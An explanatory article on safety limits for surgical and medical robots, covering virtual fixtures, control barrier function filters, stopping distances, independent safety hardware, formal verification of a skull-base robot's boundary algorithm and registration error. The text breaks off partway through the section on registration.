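# Safe operating envelopes for surgical and medical robots: enforced limits, operator authorisation and the evidence for both

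## What is an operating envelope in a medical robot?

Medical robots move instruments, radiation beams or limbs under computer control during treatment. A robot's operating envelope is the set of positions, speeds, forces, energies and system conditions within which it may act. The manufacturer sets some of these limits for every patient, while others come from a plan that a surgeon approves for one patient on one day.

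A robot for knee replacement provides a simple example. To fit an artificial joint, the surgeon has to saw off the worn ends of the thigh bone and shin bone at exact angles. Before the first cut, software builds a model of the joint, commonly from a CT scan, and the surgeon plans the cuts on it. The surgeon then guides a powered saw attached to a robotic arm. The arm follows the surgeon's hand with little resistance while the blade stays inside the planned cut. At the edge of the plan, the arm holds firm and the saw stops. Ligaments that the new joint may depend on and a large artery behind the knee lie not far beyond that edge.

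The edge of the cut is a limit on position. An envelope usually has several other dimensions as well:

| Dimension | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Position | The saw blade stays within the planned cut |
| Speed | An instrument tip inside the body moves no faster than a set speed |
| Force | A leg exoskeleton bends the knee with no more than a set torque |
| Energy or dose | A radiotherapy robot delivers the prescribed dose and then stops |
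| Time | A heated tool switches off after a set number of seconds against tissue |
| System conditions | The saw runs only while the tracking camera sees the markers on the bone |

All of these limits apply at once. If *x* is everything the robot measures about itself and its surroundings at a given moment, each limit can be written as a function *g*ᵢ(*x*) that is zero or positive as long as the limit holds. The envelope is the set of all *x* for which every *g*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ 0. If even one value is negative, the robot is outside the envelope, even if it meets the other limits by a wide margin.

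The envelope is defined in terms of what the robot measures, so the definition has to include system conditions. If somebody knocks the markers on the bone, the robot computes the edge of the cut in the wrong place and enforces that wrong edge. Similarly, a robot cannot limit how hard its instrument presses on tissue unless it can measure or estimate that force. Even a robot that senses force does not necessarily limit it. In September 2026 the US company Intuitive announced European clearance for force-feedback instruments on its da Vinci 5 robot. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes these instruments as letting the surgeon feel pushing and pulling through the console controls. The surgeon still decides how to respond to the force.

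### Limits and the ways past them

A hard limit is one that the device will not cross, whatever the person at the controls commands, unless somebody changes the limit itself. A soft limit triggers a warning or some resistance, and the user can pass it by confirming or by pushing on. The knee saw could have either kind. If the motor cuts out at the edge and stays off however hard the surgeon leans on the handle, the limit is hard. If the screen turns red and the arm drags a little while the blade keeps running, it is soft. Designers can also nest the two, with a warning a millimetre before the stop. (The software boundary that produces the drag or the stop goes by the name of virtual fixture.)

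Two further terms, override and authorisation, are often confused in everyday speech. An override is any passage beyond a warning or a limit, whether or not anyone formally approved it. An authorisation is a recorded act by which an identified and entitled person permits a specified movement or change of limit. If the operator, meaning the person who holds control of the robot at that moment, leans through a soft limit to reach a spur of bone, that is an override without authorisation. The robot's log may show a spike in force but no name or reason. If the surgeon instead finds the planned cut two millimetres too shallow, reopens the plan, moves the cut and confirms the change under a personal login, the change is authorised. No override occurs, because the saw now works inside a new envelope.

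An emergency stop takes movement away rather than permitting it, so anyone near the robot should be able to press it without authorisation. The robot then enters its safe state, which may mean holding still, withdrawing the tool or cutting its power. A stop button helps if the robot is doing something wrong and a person notices in time, but it doesn't help if the robot fails to do something necessary.

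A surgeon can also get around a limit by putting the robot aside and finishing by hand, since the envelope restricts only the robot. This workaround does not appear in any of these categories. In a knee replacement, the joint is already open and ordinary saws are usually within reach, so even a very strict hard limit may delay the operation by only a few minutes. In keyhole surgery from a console, the team must first withdraw the instruments and may have to open the patient, so the same refusal can be dangerous.

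### How people and robots share control

In teleoperation, the surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of hand controls, and the robot reproduces those movements with instruments inside the patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* describes Intuitive's da Vinci robots as working this way, with the surgeon controlling every movement from the console. The computer in between can scale large hand movements down to small instrument movements and filter out tremor. Since every command passes through software before anything moves, the robot can in principle check each one against the whole envelope. However, *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a review in *Frontiers in Science*, points out that the surgeon's move from the bedside to a console affects relations with the rest of the team, especially when the console is closed.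 An assistant at the table may see a robotic arm pressing against the patient's side when the surgeon, looking into the viewer, does not.

With the knee saw, by contrast, the surgeon and the robot hold the tool together. The surgeon moves it while the arm provides resistance. Because the surgeon's hand moves the tool directly, not through a computer, the robot cannot correct a bad command before it reaches the tool. It can push back, lock or cut the motor. Some of these devices are handheld, such as the TMINI, a knee tool from the US company Think Surgical. It follows a plan from a CT scan and compensates for the movement of the surgeon's hand, according to *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), a review of robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale.

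In a third arrangement, the robot carries out a plan by itself once the surgeon has approved it. Think Surgical's TSolution One prepares bone for hip and knee implants this way. Its software designs a procedure around the patient's anatomy, the surgeon revises or accepts it, and the team aligns the plan with the patient's position on the table, a step called registration. The robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. The AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a water jet after the surgeon has completed a treatment map from ultrasound and camera images. While the robot carries out the approved plan, nobody has a hand on the tool to feel when something goes wrong, so detecting problems depends on the envelope and a person watching.

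Radiotherapy robots fit this last pattern closely, even though no instrument enters the body. *Surgery 4.0*, a review of the digital operating room, describes a robotic platform that delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the head while the clinician supervises. The most important limits are on dose and position, and patient movement is the obvious threat to both.

The operator of a rehabilitation robot or powered prosthesis is often the patient, who has no surgical training and may wear the device for hours without a clinician in the room. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, describe a lower-limb device that helps with balance and an active prosthetic leg that senses the wearer's intention to move and adjusts without the wearer's direct attention. Limits on torque, speed and joint range serve roughly the same purpose in these devices as the edge of the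 cut does for a surgical saw. A rule that an entitled person must authorise every exception would be harder to apply here, since the patient may be alone when an exception is needed.

### Levels of autonomy

How much a robot does without a person is a separate question from how tight its limits are, and the field has a scale for it. Cars already had one when Yang and colleagues, writing an editorial in the journal *Science Robotics*, proposed six levels for medical robots. Lee and colleagues later adapted the scale to surgery and used it to sort the robots that the FDA had cleared. The two versions agree in outline but differ at the bottom:

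| Level | Yang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands; includes teleoperation | The device has no robotic equipment |
| 1, robot assistance | The robot guides or assists while a person keeps continuous control | The surgeon controls all movement; includes teleoperation, tremor filtering and motion constraints |
| 2, task autonomy | A person starts a specific task and the robot performs it | The robot runs preprogrammed actions that the surgeon has selected |
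| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies; a person selects or approves one | The robot proposes plans for the individual patient, then carries out the approved one |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | The robot selects the best plan, the surgeon approves it, and the robot can finish without help |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot performs an entire operation with no person needed | The robot plans and operates without prior approval |

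The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for an envelope. Yang and colleagues define it as the change from continuous to discrete control. At level 2, for example, the surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go and the robot sews them. At level 1 the surgeon steers continuously and the limit is a backup, but from level 2 upwards the limit has to constrain the robot between one human decision and the next.

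At the higher levels of the scale, a robot's rating depends on which part of the work is considered. The international technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 breaks autonomy into four functions, which Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, list as generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring the result. A bone-milling robot generates a plan and executes it, but the surgeon selects it. Lee and colleagues therefore put the TSolution One at level 3. *Surgery 4.0* rates bone milling at level 4 because the robot removes tissue in a programmed sequence rather than by hand. The machines do much the same thing in both accounts, so a level is hard to interpret without its definition.

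With that caution, the count by Lee and colleagues is still a useful picture of what had reached the US market by the end of 2023. They screened 37,981 records from FDA databases, covering clearances from January 2015 to December 2023, and identified 49 different surgical robots. Of these, 42 (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3, the highest level any of them reached. These three mill bone, guide needles for prostate biopsy and harvest hair follicles for transplants. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* repeats the 6% and gives suturing as an example of what these robots can do alone, but none of the three sutures.

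The figures count designs rather than operations, so a robot used in thousands of hospitals counts the same as one used in a handful. Lee and colleagues also left out radiotherapy and focused-ultrasound robots, because these need no incision, and a single researcher did the screening. Perhaps the most revealing finding is that only 19 of the 49 robots came with clinical testing data, including all three at level 3 but just 13 of the 42 at level 1. Most of the robots reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, under which a manufacturer must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

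The FDA's terminology has not fit such a scale of autonomy well. Lee and colleagues report that since 2015 the agency has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to stress that the surgeon moves the instruments directly and continuously and that the robots have no autonomy. That description does not fit the seven robots they place at levels 2 and 3. FDA slides on autonomy in medical devices are closer to the scale, listing surgical robots "with autonomous assistance features" beside insulin pumps that adjust their own delivery.

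Clearances have continued since Lee and colleagues finished their count. In June 2026 LEM Surgical (2026) announced a second clearance for Dynamis, a spine robot that can steady a vertebra with one arm while another carries out the intervention. A month later Momentis Surgical (2026) announced that its Anovo robot, already included in the count, may now also work through several incisions. This clearance gives surgeons more routes into the body but does not let the robot do more of the operation. Nordqvist reports that robots that operate on soft tissue by themselves remain experimental, with the advanced demonstrations confined to animals and to tissue outside the body.

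In September 2026 the FDA released a 50-page draft guidance on what manufacturers of surgical robots should submit before sale. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) lists system stability, latency, and the control of instrument motion and position among the topics in the guidance, all of which bear on an operating envelope. The agency has also scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026. The workshop announcement, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (FDA, 2026), focuses on robots that act autonomously or that a surgeon operates from a distance.

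Lee and colleagues observe that the present safeguard for robots at levels 2 and 3 is a surgeon who reviews and decides what the robot will do, and they doubt that this will be enough at higher levels. It is already demanding at levels 2 and 3, because the person whose errors the envelope should catch can often override it. For example, the knee saw might stop two millimetres short of where the surgeon wants to cut. The surgeon may be right, because the markers have slipped and the bone beyond the limit has to be removed, or may have misjudged the angle, with a ligament on the other side. The saw stops in the same way in both cases. A limit that the surgeon can remove with a tap on the screen therefore gives little protection against the surgeon's errors, but one that nobody can remove may block a movement that the patient needs.

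## How does a robot stop itself at a limit?

When the knee saw reaches the edge of the plan, the surgeon feels a single event: the saw stops. Behind it is a control loop, a series of measurements and calculations that the robot's computer repeats many times a second. Designs differ, but one cycle usually goes like this:

1. Sensors measure the angles of the robot's joints, and software calculates the tool's position from them. If the patient can move, a tracking camera supplies the patient's position too.
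2. Software calculates the distance from the tool to the boundary.
3. It checks whether the movement requested for the next instant is permissible at that distance.
4. A permissible command goes to the motors unchanged. Otherwise the software reduces the command, redirects it or blocks it.
5. Separate electronics check that the cycle ran on time and gave plausible results. If it did not, they cut power to the motors.

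Bowyer, Davies and Rodriguez y Baena (2014) survey the field in *Active Constraints/Virtual Fixtures* and sort the published methods by how they define, evaluate and enforce constraints. A constraint is defined before the control loop starts, and the loop cannot correct an error in the definition. The robot evaluates and enforces the constraint in every cycle, and enforcement depends heavily on how the robot is built.

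### Walls made of springs

A virtual fixture exists only in software. Abbott, Marayong and Okamura (2007), in *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation*, compare it to a ruler, which helps a person draw a straighter line than they could freehand. The ruler is like a guidance fixture. A forbidden-region fixture instead covers a volume the tool should stay out of, such as the space around an artery, and has no effect while the tool is elsewhere.

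A common way to build such a wall is to imitate a spring. Once the tool enters the forbidden region, the motors push back in proportion to how deep it has gone:

*F* = *k* × *x*

Here *x* is the depth past the wall and *k* is the stiffness. At the wall *x* is zero, so the force is zero, and the tool meets resistance only once it has passed the wall. Suppose *k* is 20 newtons per millimetre and the surgeon pushes the tool with 40 newtons, roughly the weight of four litres of water. The tool comes to rest where the two forces balance, 40 / 20 = 2 mm past the wall. With 60 newtons it would rest at 3 mm. A designer can allow for this by placing the wall 2 mm short of the artery, but then a surgeon who pushes lightly will stop short of tissue that may need to be removed.

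Some fixtures are much softer. *Learning Geometry-Aware Virtual Fixtures From Sparse Demonstrations* (2026) describes a guide for cutting artificial tissue with a surgical robot. Its nominal stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre, so a push of 2 newtons moves the tool 2 mm. That much movement is acceptable in a guide, but probably not in a barrier protecting an artery.

A stiffer spring would keep the tool from sinking as far into the wall, but the control loop limits how stiff the spring can be. The computer reads the position, calculates a force and holds that force until the next reading. As the tool moves out of the wall, the held force is slightly too large for the current depth, so the wall can return more energy than the hand put in. Above a certain stiffness, the tool starts to buzz or bounce. Abbott and colleagues looked for this threshold on a rig with a single axis of movement. Users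 with large and small hands tried to destabilise the wall at several sampling rates, to find the stiffest wall that stayed stable. Requiring that the wall never return more energy than it receives was a much more conservative rule than a model that included the user's hand. Even so, Abbott and colleagues describe stability and effectiveness as conflicting goals for robots of this type.

The spring can be nonlinear. *Collaborative Drill Alignment in Surgical Robotics* (2025) presents a virtual drill guide that uses nonlinear springs to hold the tool on its axis while the surgeon controls movement along the axis. A designer can make a nonlinear spring's force level off at a maximum. This protects whatever the tool is pressing against, but it makes the wall a soft limit, because anyone who pushes harder than the maximum will push the tool through it.

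### Robots that move only on command

A spring wall is necessary if the surgeon's hand can move the arm directly. Abbott and colleagues call such robots impedance-type and count the da Vinci among them. Their joints turn with little friction, and their motors produce forces. An admittance-type robot has so much gearing or friction that pushing on it has almost no direct effect. A sensor measures the push, software converts it into a velocity, and the motors move the arm at that velocity. The surgeon's hand is still on the tool, as with the knee saw, but software computes every movement before the motors make it.

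A forbidden region on such a robot needs no spring, because the software removes any velocity into the region. In principle, the boundary does not give at all, however hard the surgeon pushes.

An experimental robot from Johns Hopkins University for surgery at the base of the skull works this way. Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides (2013), in *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software*, describe how its developers combined a robotic arm for neurosurgery with a navigation system that tracks optical markers. Far from a boundary the tool moves freely. Within a set distance *D* of the boundary, in the "slow zone", the software subtracts part of the velocity towards it:

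*v*′ = *v* − (1 − *d*/*D*)(*v* · *n*)*n*

In this formula, *d* is the distance to the boundary and *n* is an arrow of length one that points straight away from the boundary. If the slow zone is 5 mm deep and the tool is 2 mm from the boundary, the software removes 60% of the movement towards the boundary and none of the movement along it. At the boundary, the software removes all movement towards it, so the tool can only slide along it or back away.

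In keyhole surgery, limiting only the tool's tip may not be enough, because the long shaft pivots at the incision and its side can press on a vessel while the tip is safely elsewhere. The software in Kastritsi and Doulgeri's *A passive admittance controller to enforce Remote Center of Motion* (2022) applies the limit to the whole tool. It adds a repulsive force to its model of how the tool should move. This force grows without bound as the tool nears the forbidden surface, so no finite push can overcome it.

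In Kastritsi and Doulgeri's design, a camera supplies the surface as a cloud of points, with gaps that a thin tool could slip through. They close the gaps by placing a sphere around every point, just large enough to contain the cube of space that the point represents. With 1,000 points per cubic centimetre, each cube is 1 mm wide and each sphere has a radius of about 0.87 mm. They proved that the tool stays out of the forbidden region in all practical cases and tried the controller on a real arm, though the anatomy around it was virtual. Simply combining their earlier controllers, one for the pivot and one for the forbidden region, had caused stability problems, so limits that work separately may not work together.

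Even a rigid software wall can let the tool through if a joint or link in the robot's arm flexes between the motor and the tip. Abbott and colleagues describe an experiment with eight users in which a physical spring between the tool and the motorised stage stood in for a flexible joint. Software that shifted the wall to allow for the robot's momentum and the behaviour of the user's hand kept the tool out of the forbidden region.

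When a surgeon operates the robot from a console, the designer must decide whether to put the wall on the patient's side or the surgeon's side. Abbott and colleagues found that a wall on the patient's side was best at resisting disturbances to the instrument, while a wall on the surgeon's side was best at resisting the surgeon's own movements into the forbidden region. The designer can also make the instrument follow a software point that tracks the surgeon's hand up to the boundary and stays there if the hand continues. This keeps the instrument out of the forbidden region even if the hand controls are too weak to hold the surgeon back, but the instrument's movement then no longer matches the hand's.

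### Safety filters

In the slow zone, the software cuts the requested speed by a percentage that depends only on the distance to the limit, so a surgeon who pushes twice as hard still approaches the limit twice as fast. A safety filter caps the approach speed regardless of the speed requested.

The cap comes from a control barrier function, usually written *h*. Arslan and Atanasov (2026), in *Control Barrier Corridors*, define it by three conditions. First, *h* is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every other. Second, its slope is not zero at the boundary, so the direction of increasing safety is always clear there. Third, from every safe state at least one available command keeps *h* from falling too fast. For a single flat wall, the distance to the wall will do as *h*. The limit on how fast it may fall is

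d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where *γ* is a constant that the designer chooses. The closer the tool is to the wall, the more slowly it may approach. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) calls this linear form the standard choice for robot arms under velocity control. Among all commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter then picks the one nearest to the request. In mathematical terms, it minimises the squared difference between the requested and the granted velocity, subject to the inequality.

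Suppose *γ* is 4 per second and the tool is 5 mm from the wall. The surgeon requests 30 mm/s towards the wall and 10 mm/s along it. The tool may approach at no more than 4 × 5 = 20 mm/s, so the filter grants 20 towards the wall and leaves the 10 alone. Reducing the sideways movement too would only take the result further from the request. The same request at other distances gives:

| Distance left | Cap towards the wall | Granted towards the wall | Granted along the wall |
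|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 40 mm/s | 30 mm/s | 10 mm/s |
| 5 mm | 20 mm/s | 20 mm/s | 10 mm/s |
| 1 mm | 4 mm/s | 4 mm/s | 10 mm/s |
| 0 mm | 0 mm/s | 0 mm/s | 10 mm/s |

If the surgeon keeps pushing, the distance shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero. Starting from 5 mm, about 0.09 mm is left after one second. The slow zone behaves similarly, except that its *γ* equals the requested speed divided by the depth of the zone, so the distance shrinks faster when the surgeon requests a higher speed. In a zone 5 mm deep, *γ* is 6 per second at 30 mm/s and 12 per second at 60 mm/s.

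A robot with several limits needs an inequality for each, and sometimes no command lets the filter satisfy them all. For example, a vessel 1 mm from the tool might move towards it at 6 mm/s with the heartbeat. With *γ* at 4, the gap may close at no more than 4 mm/s, so the tool has to retreat at 2 mm/s or faster. But if there is a second boundary 0.3 mm behind the tool, the tool may retreat at no more than 1.2 mm/s, so it cannot satisfy both limits. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) claims only that such filters can intervene directly when their assumptions about the model and about feasibility hold. When those assumptions fail, the robot needs a separate fallback.

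Surgical researchers have tried the method on several tasks. *Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025) applies it to cutting growths out of the lining of the gut through an endoscope. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) uses an ellipsoid as the safe set, which takes effect once the robot begins a stitch and keeps the robot from pulling the needle hard enough to tear tissue. *SSP* (2026) places a filter over a learned policy, which brings additional difficulties.

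### Delay and braking

What leaves the filter is a velocity command, and the tool is a piece of metal that takes time to obey it. If the robot needs some time to sense, calculate and respond, and can then slow down at a rate *a*, its stopping distance from speed *v* is

stopping distance = *v* × delay + *v*²/(2*a*)

If a tool is moving at 20 mm/s and the robot brakes at 200 mm/s² after a delay of 50 milliseconds, the tool travels 1 mm during the delay and another 1 mm while braking, for a total of 2 mm. At 40 mm/s, it travels 2 mm during the delay and 4 mm while braking, for a total of 6 mm. Doubling the speed triples the stopping distance in this example because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

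This sets an upper limit on *γ*. With *γ* at 4 per second, the filter allows 20 mm/s at a distance of 5 mm, and the robot could stop in 2 mm. A surgeon might find that sluggish and ask for a higher value. With *γ* at 20, a tool approaching at 30 mm/s keeps its full speed until it is 1.5 mm from the wall. Stopping from 30 mm/s takes 3.75 mm, so the tool ends up at least 2.25 mm beyond the wall, even though every command satisfied the inequality. Arslan and Atanasov note that the performance and caution of these filters depend significantly on the decay rate, and describe research that adjusts the rate while the robot runs.

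The guarantee therefore depends on how well the arm follows its commands. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* states that the robot stays in the safe region if the velocity controller tracks the safe velocity. According to *Grasp Execution Without a Planner*, the guarantee extends to the arm's full dynamics if the tracking error decays exponentially and the designer shrinks the safe set to allow for that error. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) takes a similar approach with a heavy industrial arm, placing the software boundary a set margin inside the physical wall and building the arm's limited tracking accuracy into the filter. An industrial arm can usually give up a few centimetres of workspace, but in a knee replacement a margin of 2 mm may leave behind bone that the surgeon has to remove.

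### Where the check has to sit

A filter protects the patient only from commands that pass through it. This is easy to get wrong in shared autonomy, where a person and assistance software steer together. A common method takes a weighted average of the two:

target = (1 − *α*) × person's target + *α* × software's target

Suppose a vessel lies straight ahead, and the surgeon steers 3 mm to the left of it while the software steers 3 mm to the right. Either path is safe, so separate checks on the two inputs would pass both, but with *α* at one half the average goes through the middle of the vessel.

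Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, put the filter after the blending step. Their program, BarrierIK, runs where the robot converts a target for the tool into joint angles, a calculation known as inverse kinematics. There it can also account for the distance from obstacles to every link of the arm, not just to the tip. Inputs from both the person and the assistance software must pass through BarrierIK.

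BarrierIK was tested in simulation, with 40 runs on each of two tasks: reaching through the openings of a narrow frame, and turning the tool while obstacles moved around it. The comparison program treated closeness to an obstacle as a penalty to be weighed against accuracy. BarrierIK violated the limit for less time and by a smaller distance, but it did not eliminate violations. It works in discrete steps and solves a simplified version of the problem at each one, so between steps the arm can briefly cross a boundary that the equations treat as a hard limit.

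Ten people then used the system in virtual reality to move cubes through clutter. Assistance without the filter tended to increase collisions. Adding the filter reduced them, but collisions were fewest with the filter and no assistance. Guler and colleagues do not claim that the differences in collision counts are statistically significant. They also report jerkier joint movement when assistance and the filter were combined, which could matter in contact with tissue, and they have not yet run the program on a physical robot. The main argument for filtering after the blend is the geometry of the vessel example, which does not depend on these results.

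Anything between the filter and the motors needs the same scrutiny. A routine that runs after the filter to smooth or rescale movements can turn a permitted command back into a forbidden one. People can also bypass the filter physically. If an assistant at the table leans against an impedance-type arm, the instrument may move even though no command has gone through the software.

### Independent hardware and the safe state

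The computer that runs the control loop can freeze, read a broken sensor or contain a programming error, so designers commonly add hardware that can stop the robot even if that computer has failed.

A watchdog timer is the simplest example. The main computer has to reset it in every cycle, and if no reset arrives in time, the timer cuts power to the motors. Suppose the computer freezes just after sending a command for 20 mm/s. With a timer set to 50 milliseconds and brakes that slow the arm at 200 mm/s², the tool travels up to 1 mm before the timer runs out and another 1 mm while braking, for a total of up to 2 mm. The timer can't detect a wrong calculation, because a program that gets the distance wrong but runs on schedule will keep resetting it.

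Detecting errors in the main computer's calculations requires an independent check, which a separate safety processor with its own sensor on each joint can provide. This processor calculates the tool's position and speed and cuts power if they differ too much from the main computer's values or exceed a fixed limit. How much this helps depends on how independent the two computers are. If both use the same incorrect registration, for example, they will calculate the same wrong position.

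Errors can also arise when one part of the software passes data to another. If the filter reads a position while another routine is still updating it, the filter may calculate a distance from a mix of old and new numbers. The presentation *Towards Zero Defect Surgical Robot Systems* reports that researchers found flaws in surgical robot software, redesigned it and proved that the new version worked. The same researchers had earlier shown that the data exchange in a library for such robots always delivers fresh, uncorrupted data.

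Brakes hold the arm once the power is off. In the usual fail-safe design, springs press the brake shut and electricity holds it open, so a power cut locks the joint. Without brakes or a counterweight, an arm with low-friction joints may sag under its own weight when the motors lose power.

Whether locking the joints is a good idea depends on where the instrument is. An industrial robot that stops dead is usually safe, but a surgical robot may stop with an instrument inside a person who is breathing. Each of the common safe states can do harm in the wrong situation:

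| Safe state | Where it suits | Where it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still with the brakes on | A saw resting in a cut | An instrument in soft tissue when the patient coughs or moves |
| Cut motor power and let the arm yield | An arm pressing against the patient | An exoskeleton whose wearer is standing |
| Withdraw the tool | A needle in tissue that has started to move | A blocked way out, or a failed position sensor |
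| Switch off the saw, beam or heat | Most cutting and all radiation | A heated tool halfway through sealing a vessel |

Most robots therefore need more than one safe state, depending on what went wrong. If the filter has refused a command and everything else works, the robot can hold still with its motors on, and the surgeon can immediately move the instrument back from the limit. If the position sensors disagree, automatic withdrawal is risky because the robot no longer has a reliable measurement of its position. Staff then have to remove the instrument themselves, so they need a way to release the brakes by hand.

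A robot may also enter a safe state when it reaches the limit. Kastritsi and Doulgeri describe earlier work in which the robot stops once the distance to a sensitive organ, or the force on it, crosses a threshold. A stopping threshold is easier to check than a filter that adjusts every movement, but it has to allow for the full stopping distance at top speed, so a slow-moving tool stops much earlier than it needs to.

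### What a proof can guarantee

Testing shows how a robot behaves only in the situations someone thought to test. The skull-base robot's developers tried it on a cadaver, and the first version of its boundary kept the tool out. That version also slowed every movement near the boundary, including movements away from it, so the developers switched to the slow-zone formula above. They noticed an irregularity in the new formula where boundaries met at acute angles, but did not know whether it mattered in practice.

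In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013) set out to prove that, for any arrangement of boundaries, a tool that starts in a safe place always stays in a safe place, whatever the surgeon does.

They modelled the robot as a hybrid program, a mathematical description that combines the steps of a computer program with equations for continuous movement. In this model the surgeon may apply any force to the tool, and the arm turns the force into velocity. The boundaries are infinite planes, and the safe volume is the space on the safe side of all of them.

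The proof succeeded for a single boundary and a controller that reacts instantly, but the skull-base robot could take up to 18.2 milliseconds to react. In that time, a tool moving at 55 mm/s could cross a slow zone 1 mm deep. Kouskoulas and colleagues therefore redesigned the algorithm to predict the tool's path up to the next cycle. They distinguished seven kinds of path by the tool's speed and acceleration. Four need no intervention. In the other three, the tool would cross the boundary before the next cycle, so the controller slows it just enough to prevent this.

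The prediction solved the problem for one boundary but not for several. The algorithm corrected the velocity for one plane at a time, so a later correction could undo an earlier one. An attempt to prove that it worked for several boundaries produced a counterexample, which confirmed the suspicion about acute angles.

For example, suppose two walls meet at 60 degrees and the tool slides along wall A into the corner at 2 mm/s. About 1.7 mm/s of that velocity is into wall B, so the software cancels it by adding 1.7 mm/s straight away from B. Because the angle between the walls is acute, this correction also pushes the tool into wall A at almost 0.9 mm/s, and the tool could slip out through the edge where the two boundaries meet. A safety filter that treats both walls at once would allow no movement here, because any velocity closer than zero to the requested one would break one of the two limits.

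Kouskoulas and colleagues fixed the fault by scaling the velocity down instead of subtracting from it. Near a boundary, the new algorithm scales down the whole velocity, including the part along the boundary, and any plane processed later can only scale it down further. Movements away from a boundary keep their speed unless another boundary limits them. The drawback is that the tool now sticks at the boundary, which felt slippery to the surgeon under the subtractive algorithm.

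They proved this version correct for any number of planes at any angles in three dimensions. The proof has 156,024 steps and 140 main cases, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it. Their proof for a single boundary in two dimensions, in *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software*, had 1,582 steps. Kouskoulas and colleagues acknowledge there that proofs become harder as the system grows, which may limit how much of a complete surgical robot anyone can verify this way.

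*Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* argues for barrier functions partly on the ground that virtual fixtures lack formal safety guarantees. That may be a fair description of many spring walls, but it is too broad as a general statement, since Kouskoulas and colleagues had proved one safe twelve years earlier. Both methods can come with a proof, and both proofs depend on assumptions about the robot. The assumptions behind the skull-base proof include the following:

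- The tool is a single point. The proof does not cover the shaft behind the tip.
- The arm carries out each velocity quickly and accurately enough for its errors to be negligible, and it does not bend.
- The controller never takes longer than its maximum delay.
- The surgeon's force changes at a steady rate within each cycle. A sudden jerk between two readings falls outside the model.
- The ratio between force and speed is constant, although on the actual robot it varies with force.
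- The program running on the robot matches the algorithm in the proof.

The flat planes also restrict the shape of the safe volume, which cannot have a hollow or a bend. The surgeon therefore cannot use it to describe a safe passage that curves around a nerve. *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020) makes the same objection to constraints of this kind near complex anatomy, and instead builds its boundaries from triangulated models of the patient's organs. Kouskoulas and colleagues suggest adding and removing planes as the tool moves, but leave the proof for future work.

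Finally, the model gives the controller the exact distance to every plane, but no sensor can measure distance exactly. Ayub and Hasan (2017), in *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, added probabilities to the formal analysis of an algorithm of this type. A designer can also allow for uncertainty by adding a margin. If the measured distance is never wrong by more than half a millimetre, moving every plane inward by half a millimetre keeps the tip on the right side of the true boundary. Someone then has to establish that the error stays within half a millimetre in a living patient for the whole operation.

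## How is the boundary drawn, and how wrong can it be?

Even if the sensors stay within that half-millimetre, the boundary can still be in the wrong place, because it starts as an outline on a scan that may be weeks old. The surgical team has to transfer the outline to a patient on a table. For an operation on bone, the usual steps are:

1. A CT or MRI scanner records the anatomy as a stack of slices. CT shows bone sharply but shows many nerves poorly.
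2. Software or a technician marks which parts of each slice belong to which structure, and the software joins these outlines into a three-dimensional model.
3. The surgeon plans the cuts on the model, sets margins around the structures to protect and approves the plan.
4. In the operating room, the team registers the plan to the patient.
5. A tracking camera follows markers on the patient and on the tool.
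6. During the operation, the team touches known landmarks with a probe to check that the alignment still holds.

Most decisions about the boundary come before the first cut. Souipas reviewed commercial orthopaedic robots in *Online surgical tool tracking for active constraints in robotic surgery* and found that those that push back against the surgeon's hand rely mainly on preoperative imaging and do not let the surgeon define a new region during the operation. In a master's thesis in Milan, Vantadori (2018) described an alternative in which the surgeon outlines a safety area freehand with a cursor and software builds a protected volume from the selected points. This method needs no preoperative scan, but the surgeon can only outline what is visible, and the structures that most need protection are often hidden.

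The surgeon approves the plan as it appears on the scan, before registration, so the approval gives no assurance that the plan will be in the right place on the patient.

### Registration

In the simplest form of registration, the surgeon touches several points on the patient with a tracked probe, and software matches them to the same points on the scan. If *p*ᵢ is a point on the scan and *q*ᵢ is the same point as the probe measured it, the software looks for the rotation *R* and the shift *t* that make this sum as small as possible:

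Σ |*R p*ᵢ + *t* − *q*ᵢ|²

The points never match perfectly, and the software can display the average distance that remains. This figure measures how closely the points fit, not how accurate the registration is. Suppose the surgeon touches points on one side of a bone, and each time the probe rests on 2 mm of cartilage that the CT scan does not show. The software can fit these points by shifting the whole model 2 mm, so the displayed average is close to zero even though the model is 2 mm out of place.

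Small rotations cause a similar problem. If the touched points are close together and the fit is rotated by one degree too far, the model may match well at those points while a structure 60 mm away is about 1 mm out of place. Widely spaced points that surround the region where the surgeon will cut are better.

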